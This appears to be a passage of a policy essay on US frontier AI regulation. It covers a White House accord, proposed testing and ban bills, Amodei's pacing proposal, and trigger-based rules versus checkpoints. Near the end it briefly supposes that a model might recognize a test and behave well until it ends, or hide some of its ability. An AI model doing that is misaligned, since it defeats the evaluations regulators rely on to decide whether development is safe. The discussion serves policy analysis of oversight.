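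At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each board committee aims to meet by then to review compliance. The administration's task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time, as it had 120 days from early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

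Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a broader testing program proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Developers would have to submit models trained with more than 10^26 calculations to the Department of Energy before selling them. The department would look for signs that a model might escape control and for serious threats to civil liberties and competition. One set of tests could therefore inform policy on both moderate and extreme outcomes, though testing a model's effects on competition is much harder than testing its skill at hacking.

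Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes that frontier AI legislation include risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and slower development overall. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because of the good AI could do. He would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

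Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself. It also postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compared the plan to driving a little more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If six more generations of models led to superintelligence, waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, long enough for a legislature to act.

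Other critics doubt that the rules would constrain companies. Zvi Mowshowitz worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could satisfy an auditor on paper without changing what it does. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), agreed with much of the essay but said the only federal bill Anthropic had backed would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

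*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced development until a new federal agency has written rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". A permanent ban would rule out the extremely good outcomes of superintelligence along with the extremely bad ones.

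The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might apply that definition to systems much weaker than the ones the bill's supporters fear, perhaps including some that people already use. In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections improves its chances somewhat, but Trump has resisted calls for much milder oversight.

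Most of the five measures are meant to prevent harm while leaving companies free to pursue the best outcomes, and none is mainly meant to bring those outcomes about. The joint statement did include one policy aimed at the good end of the range, which was to help useful AI spread through the economy.

### Waiting for agreed evidence

Skeptics and pessimists can both support a policy that imposes restrictions only if a trigger is met, because skeptics expect that it never will be. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described an early version used by AI companies, called an if-then commitment. The company promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, it will adopt certain protections before continuing. Karnofsky accepted that the first commitments were vague and poorly justified, but thought companies should publish them and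 keep revising them, because rigorous methods for assessing the risks could take decades to develop.

Amodei's September essay suggested a stricter arrangement, which NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* calls a system of checkpoints. Once a model reached a set level of ability, its developer could not advance or sell it until showing that it had certain safety properties. A rule that instead requires evidence of danger lets development continue while researchers argue over unclear evidence, which suits harms that people can repair. Checkpoints would stop development in the meantime, so they are better suited to harms that people can't repair.

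Either kind may act too late. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every six months and a government needs 18 months to respond. A trigger set at a quarter of the dangerous level gives only 12 months' warning, while one set at an eighth gives 18. If AI then speeds up research so that the ability doubles every three months, the trigger at an eighth gives only nine months' warning, and the government would have needed one at a sixty-fourth to get 18. Such a speedup is plausible, since the evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But a trigger set that low would also go off in many futures where AI was harmless, which would burden skeptics with much more than they had agreed to.

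In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Legislators can save time by passing the restrictions in advance, but testers will still need time to recognize the danger. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project consider this the fatal flaw in judging models one by one. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model could become, so companies might continue dangerous work with official approval. A capable model might also recognize a test and behave well until it was over.

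Their objection is strongest against triggers that depend on a model's intentions. Testers can measure more directly whether a model can break into a computer or do a month of research without help, though a model might hide some of its ability. A government could set triggers on such abilities, on the share of a company's research done by AI, and on real accidents, so that a model could not avoid every trigger by deceiving one test. The government would need better records to do this. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the best-known database of AI incidents relies on news reports, and that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals use AI.

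The two camps said in their joint statement that they were working on measurements to show which of their futures was arriving. A reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. If both sides agreed on an answer in advance, it would make a good trigger, because neither could easily dismiss it afterward. Some of that evidence should exist soon, because the companies in the White House accord are due to have outside auditors by the end of December. But under the accord, those auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. A trigger written into law would work only if the auditors' findings also reached the officials who had to act on them.
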